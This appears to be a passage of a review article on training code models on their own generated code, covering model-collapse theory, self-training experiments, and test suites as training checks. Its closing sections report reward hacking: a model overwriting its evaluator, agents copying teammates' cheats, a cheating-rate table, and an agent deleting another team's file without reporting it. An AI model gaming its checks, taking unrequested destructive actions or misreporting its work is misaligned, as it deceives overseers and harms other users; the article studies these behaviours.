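The result in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on assuming a fixed gap. The source of its synthetic labels is wrong by *c* however much data anyone collects. In the accumulation theorem, by contrast, synthetic labels come from a model that has learned from the real data, so they are wrong only because of sampling noise. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse a version in which the gap can close. Each round's model produces the next round's synthetic data, and real data make up a share 1 − *p* of every round. The error then approaches *σ*²*d*/*N* divided by 1 − *p*², which is only 10% more than *σ*²*d*/*N*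 when *p* is 30%. If almost no real data remain, the error grows with every round, as it does under replacement.

Code training probably lies between the two cases. A crawler picks up the output of many models, including old ones whose mistakes stay in repositories after better models have replaced those that made them. The gap is fixed for that older code, since nobody will write it again, but it changes for new code with each generation of models.

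A second paper deals with rare cases. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, assume that the skills a model needs follow a power law, in which the *i*th most common skill occurs with probability proportional to *i*^(−*β*), where *β* is greater than 1. A generator that has seen *T*₀ examples covers only about the *T*₀^(1/*β*) most common skills, because it has probably never met the others. With *β* = 1.5 and a million examples, that is roughly the top 10,000. A successor that learns from *T* of the generator's outputs has an error that scales as

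*T*^(−*c*) + *T*₀^(−*c*), where now *c* = 1 − 1/*β*.

Once *T* exceeds *T*₀, more synthetic examples hardly help. After *n* generations, the second term is *n* times as large. The paper also describes a small network trained to find greatest common divisors. When it was trained on another model's answers, its progress tapered off, and it failed to learn some divisors that a network trained on clean data had learned.

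The theory assumes that a model answers correctly only about items it has seen, and that each item has one right answer. This is too pessimistic for most programming, where models generalise, but it fits the names and argument orders of obscure interfaces rather well. The theory also assumes purely synthetic data. If any share *π* of the data is clean, the error starts to fall again after a plateau whose length is proportional to 1/*π*. Models should therefore still learn a rare library, but later, if the corpus keeps some human code for it. A library released after agents became common may have little human code to keep.

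### When human data keep arriving

People still write code, so each new corpus contains fresh human work as well as old. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a result for this case. In every round, a share *α* of the new data is real, the rest comes from the latest model, and all earlier data stay. Suppose that the learning method, given *m* clean examples, approaches the true distribution at the rate *m*^(−*p*), where *p* is now the speed of learning and not a synthetic share. Then after *t* rounds the distance from the truth shrinks at least as fast as

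*t*^(−min(*p*, *α*)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when the two are equal. If the real share is larger than *p*, contamination doesn't change the rate. If it is smaller, learning slows down. With *p* = 0.5, halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds on clean data. If only 20% of the new data are real, it takes 32 times as many.

Some theorems require even less human data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) revisits the repeated fitting of Gaussians and finds that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse. Even a share that falls towards zero is enough if it doesn't fall too quickly. However, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly as the share shrinks.

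*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers models that learn from one another in a network. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if everything upstream of it is stable, but it collapses if an unstable source can reach it through any chain of models. Code models form such networks because developers use one company's model to rewrite or grade data for another's. The result implies that the origin of synthetic code matters more than the amount.

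The theorem by Wang and colleagues assumes that a learner with enough data gets arbitrarily close to whatever distribution produced them, and that synthetic data are faithful samples from the latest model. Generation that always leans towards common patterns breaks the second condition. In the regression with a constant shift *b*, adding a share *α* of fresh human data in each round makes the total error level off at

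*b* (1 − *α*)/*α*.

If models write 30% of new code, the systematic error settles at 0.43*b*, compared with 2.3*b* at 70% and 9*b* at 90%. Fresh human code therefore limits the drift, which old human code alone could not do, but the limit rises steeply as the human share of new code falls. The drift depends on models' share of new code, not on their smaller share of all existing code.

A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive intact. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained chains of small image generators for six rounds. Each round mixed a fixed number of real images with output from the previous model, some of it deliberately perturbed. In one test, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57%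 of their proper share because borderline images had replaced good examples. If code behaves similarly, the number of files that import a rare library could stay the same while correct uses of it became scarcer. The training pools had only 128 images, so the test is weak evidence of how quickly this would happen in large corpora.

### Telling synthetic data from human data

To prevent collapse, Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to estimate how likely each passage was to be machine-written, then resampled the training data to favour passages that were probably written by humans. This prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2 and improved performance when enough human text was available.

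The method assumes a detector with accurate probabilities. This is a poor assumption for code at present, because the detectors Horikawa's team tested did poorly without commit messages and on unfamiliar agents.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues observed that a model is more confident about text it wrote itself than about unfamiliar text. They therefore set the training loss to zero for every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, which avoids having to identify synthetic text first. With this rule, models tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. Applied to code, the rule would stop reinforcing a swallowed exception that the model already predicts with high confidence, but the model would still learn from a correction because its tokens would fall below the threshold. The tests covered encyclopedia text, common-sense reasoning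 and school mathematics, so they don't show how much useful training signal the rule would discard in code, where many tokens are easy to predict.

### Human code as the standard

Most of these theorems measure error as distance from the original data, which suits a model of English prose better than a model of programs. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data come from a fixed, biased source, the chain converges to the biased distribution. Public human code contains bugs and injection flaws, so even a chain that avoided collapse completely would still reproduce them at the human rate.

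The formula *p*²*c*² counts any difference between synthetic and human labels as error, even one that a programmer would call a repair. SwallowCode's rewrites would count as errors, although they made better training data. Developers can use the theorems to predict how far a chain of models will drift from human code, but they have to run the programs to find out whether the drift makes them worse. A theory of training on synthetic data that has been checked this way needs different assumptions.

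## Experiments that train code models on their own code

Since late 2025, several teams have had code models write programs, then fine-tuned each model on a selection of its own programs, in some cases repeatedly. The results conflict. One model lost almost nine tenths of its score in five rounds, while in another experiment a closely related model improved slightly over five rounds on a similar amount of unfiltered code.

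### Five rounds with five review policies

Song and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with four open models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. The resulting model then wrote the next round's programs, which replaced the previous ones.

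With no review, every program went into training. The compile gate kept programs with valid syntax, as checked by Python's `compile()` function. The quality gate kept programs of at least 50 tokens with little repetition. For the other two gates, called self-gates, the model wrote 20,000 programs and ranked them, and the top quarter went into training. The perplexity gate ranked programs by the probability the model assigned to their text. The self-scoring gate ranked them by log *P*(good) − log *P*(bad), where *P*(good) and *P*(bad) are the probabilities the model assigned to the words "good" and "bad" when asked to judge the program.

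The team tested each model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extended tests. The table gives pass@1 (the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt) before the first round and after the fifth. Bold marks the highest final score in each row.

| Model | Benchmark | Start | No review | Compile | Quality rules | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
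| SantaCoder | HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | **10.4** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| StarCoder2 | HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| Code Llama | HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | **17.1** | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder | MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | **6.9** | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | **12.7** | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
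| StarCoder2 | MBPP+ | 49.2 | **17.2** | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Code Llama | MBPP+ | 38.8 | **21.4** | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model ended below its starting score under all five policies. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to below 1% under each policy.

### What a gate can change

The reweighting formula from the first section, *q*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *c*) / *Z*(*x*), shows how much each gate could have helped. Suppose that the gate accepts every program the model is likely to write with the same probability *κ*. The share it accepts, *Z*(*x*), is then also *κ*, and

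*q*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) · *κ* / *κ* = *p*(*c* | *x*).

Song and colleagues prove that once a self-gate has become a rubber stamp, the next model learns from the same distribution as it would without a gate. The result also covers a gate that always keeps the top quarter of programs, if its ranking is no longer related to the programs themselves. Each program then has a one in four chance of acceptance, so the gate discards 15,000 of the 20,000 programs without changing the distribution.

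A compile gate also accepts both correct and incorrect programs, as long as they compile. It can raise the share of correct programs only by removing programs with invalid syntax. In the fifth round, the gate for Qwen2.5-Coder accepted 89.8% of candidates. Since every correct program compiles, the correct share rose by a factor of at most 1/0.898, or about 1.11. For example, if 10% of the candidates were correct, about 11% of the accepted programs were.

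Self-gates can work in principle. Suppose that a self-gate's acceptance probabilities never differ from an outside gate's by more than *ε*, and that the outside gate accepts at least a share *z* of the model's programs. Song and colleagues prove that the two distributions of accepted programs differ by at most 2*ε*/*z*, summed over all programs. The largest possible difference is 2. With *ε* = 0.05, the bound is 0.11 for a lenient gate that accepts 90% of programs and 1 for a strict gate that accepts 10%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the strict gates that one would most like a model to replace.

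Nothing in the formula makes a model worse at programming, so the large drops in the table must come from the learning step. Either 5,000 programs represent the old model poorly, or the fine-tuning does damage.

### The conclusion and the scores

Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training requires verification from outside the model, but their scores don't establish this. In the table's eight rows, an outside gate has the highest final score three times, self-scoring three times and no review twice. Self-scoring has the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, although they present it as the clearest case of a failing self-gate.

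The differences are also small in absolute terms. The article describes 200 attempts per problem, but every HumanEval+ score in it corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 164 problems, as if each model had attempted each problem once. If so, the final Qwen2.5-Coder models solved 7 problems with no review, 16 with the compile gate and 20 with self-scoring. Each result comes from a single training run. In a further test, the team randomly flipped some of an outside gate's verdicts. The model kept 23.0% of its starting HumanEval score with no verdicts flipped, 4.1% with 5% flipped and 25.7% with 20% flipped. Since the model kept more of its score with 20% of the verdicts flipped than with none, chance probably accounts for much of the ranking in the table.

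Much of the decline came in the first round, when the original, undamaged model wrote the programs and errors had not yet had a chance to compound. With no review, the first round accounted for between 64% and 81% of the total fall on HumanEval+ for SantaCoder, StarCoder2 and Code Llama, and about a third for Qwen2.5-Coder. With the compile gate, Qwen2.5-Coder dropped from 37.2% to 12.2% in the first round and lost another 2.4 points over the next four.

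The training recipe may explain the drop in score. With the compile gate, Qwen2.5-Coder's training loss was between 0.042 and 0.047 in every round, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 96%. Either it had nearly memorised its 5,000 programs or the programs were very repetitive. The experiment didn't include a control model fine-tuned the same way on 5,000 human-written programs. If that model also lost most of its score, this would show that the recipe is harmful regardless of who wrote the code.

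The compile gate did change the training data. In round five, 89.8% of the programs it accepted for Qwen2.5-Coder ran, compared with 33.4% with no review and 32.0% with a self-gate. But the article's definition of a program that runs appears generous. Of 500 samples from the tenth round of a compile-gated run, 11.4% ran cleanly and 78.0% stopped because a library was missing. The article counts both groups in a "relaxed" pass rate of 89.4%. A missing library may be a problem with the test machine, but when a program stops at an import, the rest of its code goes untested.

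The experiment is therefore good evidence that a syntax check doesn't protect a model from this kind of training. It provides little evidence about external checks in general, because neither of the two it compares at length tests whether a program gives the right answer.

In a small test, the model did worse with fresh data than without it. When 5% of the training programs were new, externally verified code, the model kept 18.0% of its starting score after five rounds, compared with 24.7% with the same gate and no fresh code, and 36.4% with no gate. This is weak evidence against the theory, which gives little reason to expect 5% to help so soon. If each round adds a constant bias *b*, five rounds of replacement produce a drift of 5*b*, and a 5% share of sound data reduces this only to 4.3*b*. The runs vary too much to detect a benefit that small.

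### Ten generations measured by perplexity

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) trained a longer chain of models in *Chasing Shadows*, a review of common mistakes in security research that uses language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct on 50,000 Python samples, had it write a synthetic set of the same size, and trained the next model on that set. They continued for ten generations, training each new model only on its predecessor's output.

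Evertz and colleagues then used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of the code from each generation. Both the average and the spread rose with each generation, so the first model assigned increasingly low probability to later models' code. They interpret this as accumulating error and warn of subtle bugs and vulnerabilities.

The experiment shows steady drift, but it did not include running the programs against tests. Perplexity is a poor substitute, because a correct program in an unusual style can have a high perplexity and a common bug can have a low one. The experiment also lacks a comparison with human-written code. The name of the starting dataset, self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k, indicates that StarCoder2 wrote it and that a filter kept the programs that ran successfully, so the chain drifted away from selected model-written code.

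### Unfiltered code that raised scores

*SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement, the result that fits worst with the collapse in the table. It also ran five rounds with no filter, using the instruction-tuned version of the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 MBPP exercises, and all 4,656 went into training, including failures and duplicates. Pass@1 on 500 other MBPP exercises rose from 37.9% to 41.5%.

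Long and colleagues used almost the same amount of data per round as Song and colleagues, but their training was much gentler. They passed over the data once per round and used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Their test problems also resembled the training prompts. Each of these differences could have contributed to the result, but it still shows that unfiltered self-training does not always destroy a code model within five rounds.

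The model's correct programs did become less varied. Long and colleagues drew 64 programs per exercise and counted the correct ones that differed in structure, ignoring superficial differences. The average fell from 12.8 to 8.5. The share of exercises with at least one correct program among the 64 also fell, from 72.0% to 70.4%. Pass@1 rose steadily, so tracking it alone would have hidden both declines. The model had become more reliable on problems it could often solve, but slightly less likely to solve the hardest ones at all.

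Long and colleagues reduced this loss of variety without checking any of the new programs. They damped some of the model's internal signals while it generated training data, using 50 reference solutions to choose which signals to damp. After five rounds, the model kept 89.9% of its original variety, compared with 66.4% without the damping, and pass@1 still rose, to 40.3%. The comparison uses only one training run for each method.

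Larger models can gain much more from a single round. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, whereas adjusting the randomness of the original model's output raised its score to only 43.5%.

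They explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, such as the name of a variable already in use. At others, such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. The team excluded unlikely tokens when sampling, so training on the samples made stray tokens less probable where only one token is right, while keeping several options open where more than one could work. To test this, they sampled so randomly that about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised the score, to 48.1%. The model can't have learned much about correct programs from such data, so the gain probably came from making better use of abilities it already had.

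Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the procedure over several rounds. Long and colleagues applied a version of it to their small model for five rounds, and pass@1 fell by 1.85 points. A gain that comes from removing stray tokens may be hard to repeat once most of them are gone.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on LiveCodeBench. When sampling, they removed only the least likely tokens, at most 5% of the total probability, so their data may have had less of the reshaping that Zhang and colleagues relied on. Scores rose instead when the model strictly filtered its own solutions. It first guessed the question from its solution and compared the guess with the real question, then checked the solution's facts and logic, and finally judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated each stage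 five times and kept a solution only if it passed every time. After one round of training on the kept solutions, the model's scores on two sets of contest problems rose from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%.

The gate used no tests and no stronger model, so a model's own judgement can provide useful information for at least one round. The theorem about rubber stamps covers the case where that judgement later stops separating the model's good programs from its bad ones, and a single round can't show whether that happens.

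### Tests as the gate

The most informative experiments for the improvement argument use gates that run the code. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which human-written solutions stay in the training data throughout. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions to introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with hidden tests. The fine-tuned model solved 20.4% of 470 other problems. The team then had this model write eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems and built three sets of 1,300 programs that differed only in how the programs had done on the tests.

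| Programs added to the human-written solutions | Change in pass@1, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Passed all tests | +5.15 |
| Passed at least half, but not all | +2.11 |
| Valid syntax, but failed at least one test | −0.10 |

These are averages over eight training runs, and the strictest gate did best in every run. The last set resembles the output of a compile gate, but it leaves out the programs that pass every test, which a real compile gate would also accept, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the middle gate in the same way, so that it accepted every program that passed at least half the tests, the strict gate's lead shrank to 0.98 points.

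They also varied the share of fully correct programs directly, over 23 training runs. Pass@1 rose by 7.39 points when all the programs were correct, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. The gain was almost proportional to the correct share, which suggests that the faulty programs had little effect either way. Even a set that was three quarters faulty improved the model in these tests, so faulty data need not cause a decline when human solutions remain and some of the new programs are correct.

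Letting faulty programs through the gate did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with faulty ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem, and repeating the rest to fill their places, caused no measurable loss. A training gate can therefore be strict, as long as the model writes enough programs for some to pass.

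A second round with the all-tests gate added another 2.6 points. The number of training problems with at least one fully correct program rose from 527 to 660, so the improved model also produced better training data for the next model.

The longest run in the study gave a 14-billion-parameter model a harder task, writing a complete video game project from a one-paragraph description. The gate accepted a project if the game engine started it without errors. In each of three rounds, the team added the accepted projects to 111 reference projects and trained again from the original base model. On 25 games of kinds absent from the training data, the share of projects that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. Three repeats of the process ended at an average of 43.7%.

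In one control, training on projects from a later model gave 22.4%, against 13.6% with the same number of projects from the first model, which shows that the improvement carried over between rounds. In another control, when a weaker check that accepted 887 of 888 projects replaced the gate, the first-round gain disappeared.

Starting without errors doesn't make a game correct, but this gate worked where the compile gate failed because it could reject more of the faulty output. Of the first model's 888 projects, 815 failed the launch check, all with errors that prevented the engine from reading a file, so the gate separated projects where they differed most. The compile gate for Qwen2.5-Coder rejected only a tenth of the programs in round five, and most of the remaining faults were of a kind it couldn't detect. The gain from the launch check also went beyond starting without errors. According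 to a judge model that took no part in the training, the number of projects per 100 that both started and matched their description rose from 5.0 to 14.4.

### Distance from the training of leading models

None of these experiments closely resembles how developers build a leading model. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, and the runs with the steepest decline used models with 7 billion or fewer. Those runs repeatedly fine-tuned the same model on a few thousand short Python programs, with each new set replacing the last. Developers usually train on far larger and more varied collections that retain human code, and they can restart from a new base model when a run goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues come closer by keeping human solutions, starting each round from the base model and selecting code by running it.

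The experiments are also weak evidence about code that a crawler picks up by accident. That code comes from many models, often after people have edited it, and is mixed with much larger amounts of human code in pretraining, so it concentrates any one model's habits far less than fine-tuning on that model's fresh output does. But no one has run the full tests for most files in a crawled corpus, so the favourable results from filtering code with tests don't carry over to it either.

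All six teams measured some combination of correctness, variety and perplexity, but none tracked injection flaws, duplicated logic or running time from round to round. A model trained on the database lookup from the first section would get full credit under the strictest of these gates, because the lookup passes both of its tests.

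## Tests, compilers and proofs as checks from outside the model

Much of a program can be checked by running it and comparing its output with what is required, whichever model wrote it, whereas checking a paragraph of history takes a reader who knows the period. This difference is the main reason to expect that model-written code could avoid the decline that theorists predict for prose, but it applies only to properties that someone has written a check for.

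Compilers, tests and proofs differ in how much of a program's behaviour they cover. Python's compiler checks little more than syntax, which is why the compile gate did so little for the models Song's team trained. Rust's compiler also rejects ordinary code that would use memory after releasing it. A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose, while a proof establishes a property for every possible input. The database lookup from the first section compiles and passes both its tests, but nobody could prove that it returns only rows with the requested name, because the input `x' OR '1'='1` is a counterexample.

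### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to train a model on checked code is rejection sampling:

1. The developer collects programming problems that come with tests.
2. The current model writes several programs for each problem.
3. A computer runs every program against the tests, in an isolated environment.
4. The developer keeps the programs that pass and discards the rest.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the kept programs, and may start again with the new model.

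Suppose the model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct, and the test suite passes 95% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones. The developer keeps the programs that pass, 285 correct and 70 wrong, so about 80% of them are correct. A model that learned to reproduce this mixture exactly would raise its success rate on these problems from 30% to about 80%.

The result of a second round depends on why some wrong programs pass. If each wrong program had a fresh 10% chance of passing each time, the correct share would rise to about 97%. But a test suite normally gives the same program the same verdict, so the kinds of wrong program that passed once would pass again, and the share would stay at 80%. Repeated selection with the same tests therefore can't raise the share past a limit set by the errors those tests miss.

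Real models can do better than this arithmetic suggests, because they apply what they learn from one problem to others. In the experiments by Zhou's team, models kept improving in later rounds even though the check stayed the same.

A developer who runs out of coding problems can have a model write new ones with tests. Running the code shows whether the solution and the tests agree, but both may rest on the same misreading of the task. The tests may also be bad. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks in model training. In one study, a language model wrote extra tests for weak suites, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

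### How accurate the check has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many errors a check can let through before training on the kept data fails. They studied a task with two possible answers. The old model answers wrongly with probability *p*, and the check keeps a right answer with probability *φ* and a wrong one with probability *ψ*. A new model, a simple linear classifier, learns from an unlimited supply of kept answers. It becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below the breakdown point

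*B* = 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

and gets everything wrong if *p* is above it. When *p* equals *B*, exactly half of the kept answers are wrong. For the test suite in the example, *φ* is 0.95 and *ψ* is 0.10, which puts *B* at about 0.905. The old model could be wrong nine times out of ten and still produce useful training data.

This is too optimistic for code. A classifier picks the more likely answer, so it will be right every time if just over half of its training examples are right. But a code model usually samples programs roughly in proportion to their probability, so one trained on a mixture with 49% faulty programs would still write many faulty ones.

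Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a small neural network that computes the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, a task with an exact answer. The network's first choice was within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60% of them, but ranking the candidates by the network's own probabilities didn't find the good ones. A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original. Training only on answers that passed an exact check nearly doubled the accuracy. The new network outperformed the original even with a poor check that kept every right answer and a little over half of the wrong ones.

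More data did not always help when the check was mediocre. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 examples that the check had kept produced a better model than training on a larger set, presumably because the model learned the check's mistakes more precisely from the larger set.

Over many rounds of training, those mistakes can determine what the model learns. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated training for linear regression. The check uses its own slightly wrong coefficients to predict each data point, and accepts the point if it is close enough to the prediction. In the early rounds, this removes noisy points and improves the model's estimate. In the long run, the estimate converges to the check's coefficients, whatever the true ones are. A stricter check changes how quickly the estimate converges but not the value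 it reaches.

The early gains can therefore stop or reverse if the check is no closer to the truth than the model was at the start. In one experiment, an image model trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of retraining on filtered data, while a copy retrained without the filter got much worse. The model had a lot to gain because the check contained far more information about digits than the 500 images did.

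If an invoice program's tests expect tax to be rounded down, but the law requires rounding to the nearest cent, each selection step favours programs that round down. More tests with the same mistake would only eliminate the correct programs sooner.

### Reinforcement learning from tests

Rejection sampling throws the failures away. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses them as well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the steps of a common version called group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and the tests give each one a reward *r* of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The training procedure then computes an advantage for each program,

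*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and changes the parameters so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. If two of eight programs pass, each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than one on an easy problem. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

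To see what faulty tests do, Rad and colleagues follow the probability *p* that the model writes a wrong program for a given problem. In a simplified model of the training, it changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* · (*J*/*σ*) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate, *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward, and *J* is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. For the example suite, *J* is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If *J* is positive, wrong programs die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong programs take over. This is the condition that the first section gave for any gate. The breakdown point is a stricter requirement because it concerns what a model can learn from a single round.

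The equation also shows that the method cannot improve a model that never writes a correct program. If *p* is exactly 1, it stays at 1, because the procedure has no correct programs to reinforce.

According to the theory, random errors in the tests slow training down but don't change the result it eventually reaches. Rad and colleagues confirmed the role of *J*'s sign by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupting the rewards at random. Training runs are limited in length, though, so a slower run ends at a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. With *J* reduced to 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors rejected correct code and 14.6% when most passed incorrect code.

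Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics problems in which one model reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model in the study collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

### When the same errors recur

Real test suites make systematic errors. A suite that misses a bug misses it every time, so training keeps rewarding code with that bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures the effect by training a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times.

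The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the statistical analysis made a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, Zhang confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The untrained model already made these mistakes, and their share did not grow. The runs lasted 400 steps and used small models, so the result doesn't rule out damage in longer training of stronger models.

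Other recurring errors can make training collapse. In the arithmetic experiments of Gupta and Joshi's *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker wrongly passed answers that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the trigger.

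These results are compatible with Zhang's. A bug that slips through the tests for one problem usually won't help the model pass the tests for the next, so the model has little to generalise, whereas a trigger works on every problem. The equivalent in code would be a program that exits before the tests run, or an object that evaluates as equal to anything a test compares it with. One such trick could do more harm in training than hundreds of unrelated gaps in the tests.

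Even widely used test suites often have gaps. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in which an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This is the share of tasks where a deliberate search succeeded, not the share of ordinary wrong programs that pass, which was 10% in the example. As models get better at finding such gaps, the second rate could approach the first.

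Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Zhou's team found that this is the less serious error for training. But a suite that always rejects the same unusual solutions will make the model's output less varied.

### Passing patches that maintainers reject

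A patch can pass good tests and still be unfit for the project. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, compared the SWE-bench Verified tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

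The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR expressed the models' results as a percentage of that baseline. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

Some rejections concerned style or the project's own conventions, which tests don't measure. Other patches broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, which tests are meant to catch but had missed. METR's breakdown also suggests that code quality and correctness can improve separately, since most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

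METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Since then, the benchmark's tests have nearly stopped distinguishing between models. According to Kadam, the leading system passed 97% of the tasks by September 2026. A developer who used those tests as a training gate today would accept almost everything a leading model wrote, including any code that maintainers would still object to.

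### Cheating on the check

Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both favour any program that passes the checks, even by cheating. Kadam's review found the same problem with other automatic scores. Some fixes satisfied a static analyser but not human reviewers, and some models trained by reinforcement learning on a quality score learned to write trivial code, which contains little for an analyser to flag.

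A model with access to the test machinery can cheat by changing it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, it was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Denying the model access to the evaluator prevents it from overwriting the program, and hidden tests make it harder to hard-code the answers.

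Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Examples made cheating much more common, and 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated themselves. On a new problem where they saw no one else's work, 70% of agents with that experience cheated again, compared with 32% of agents without it.

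The most recent comparison of models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives each agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the share of runs in which the agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

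| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise enough that the best models could easily rank in a different order. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The scenarios also cover much more than programming tests, and they measure how often an agent cheats, which may differ from how often a test suite would reward the cheating.

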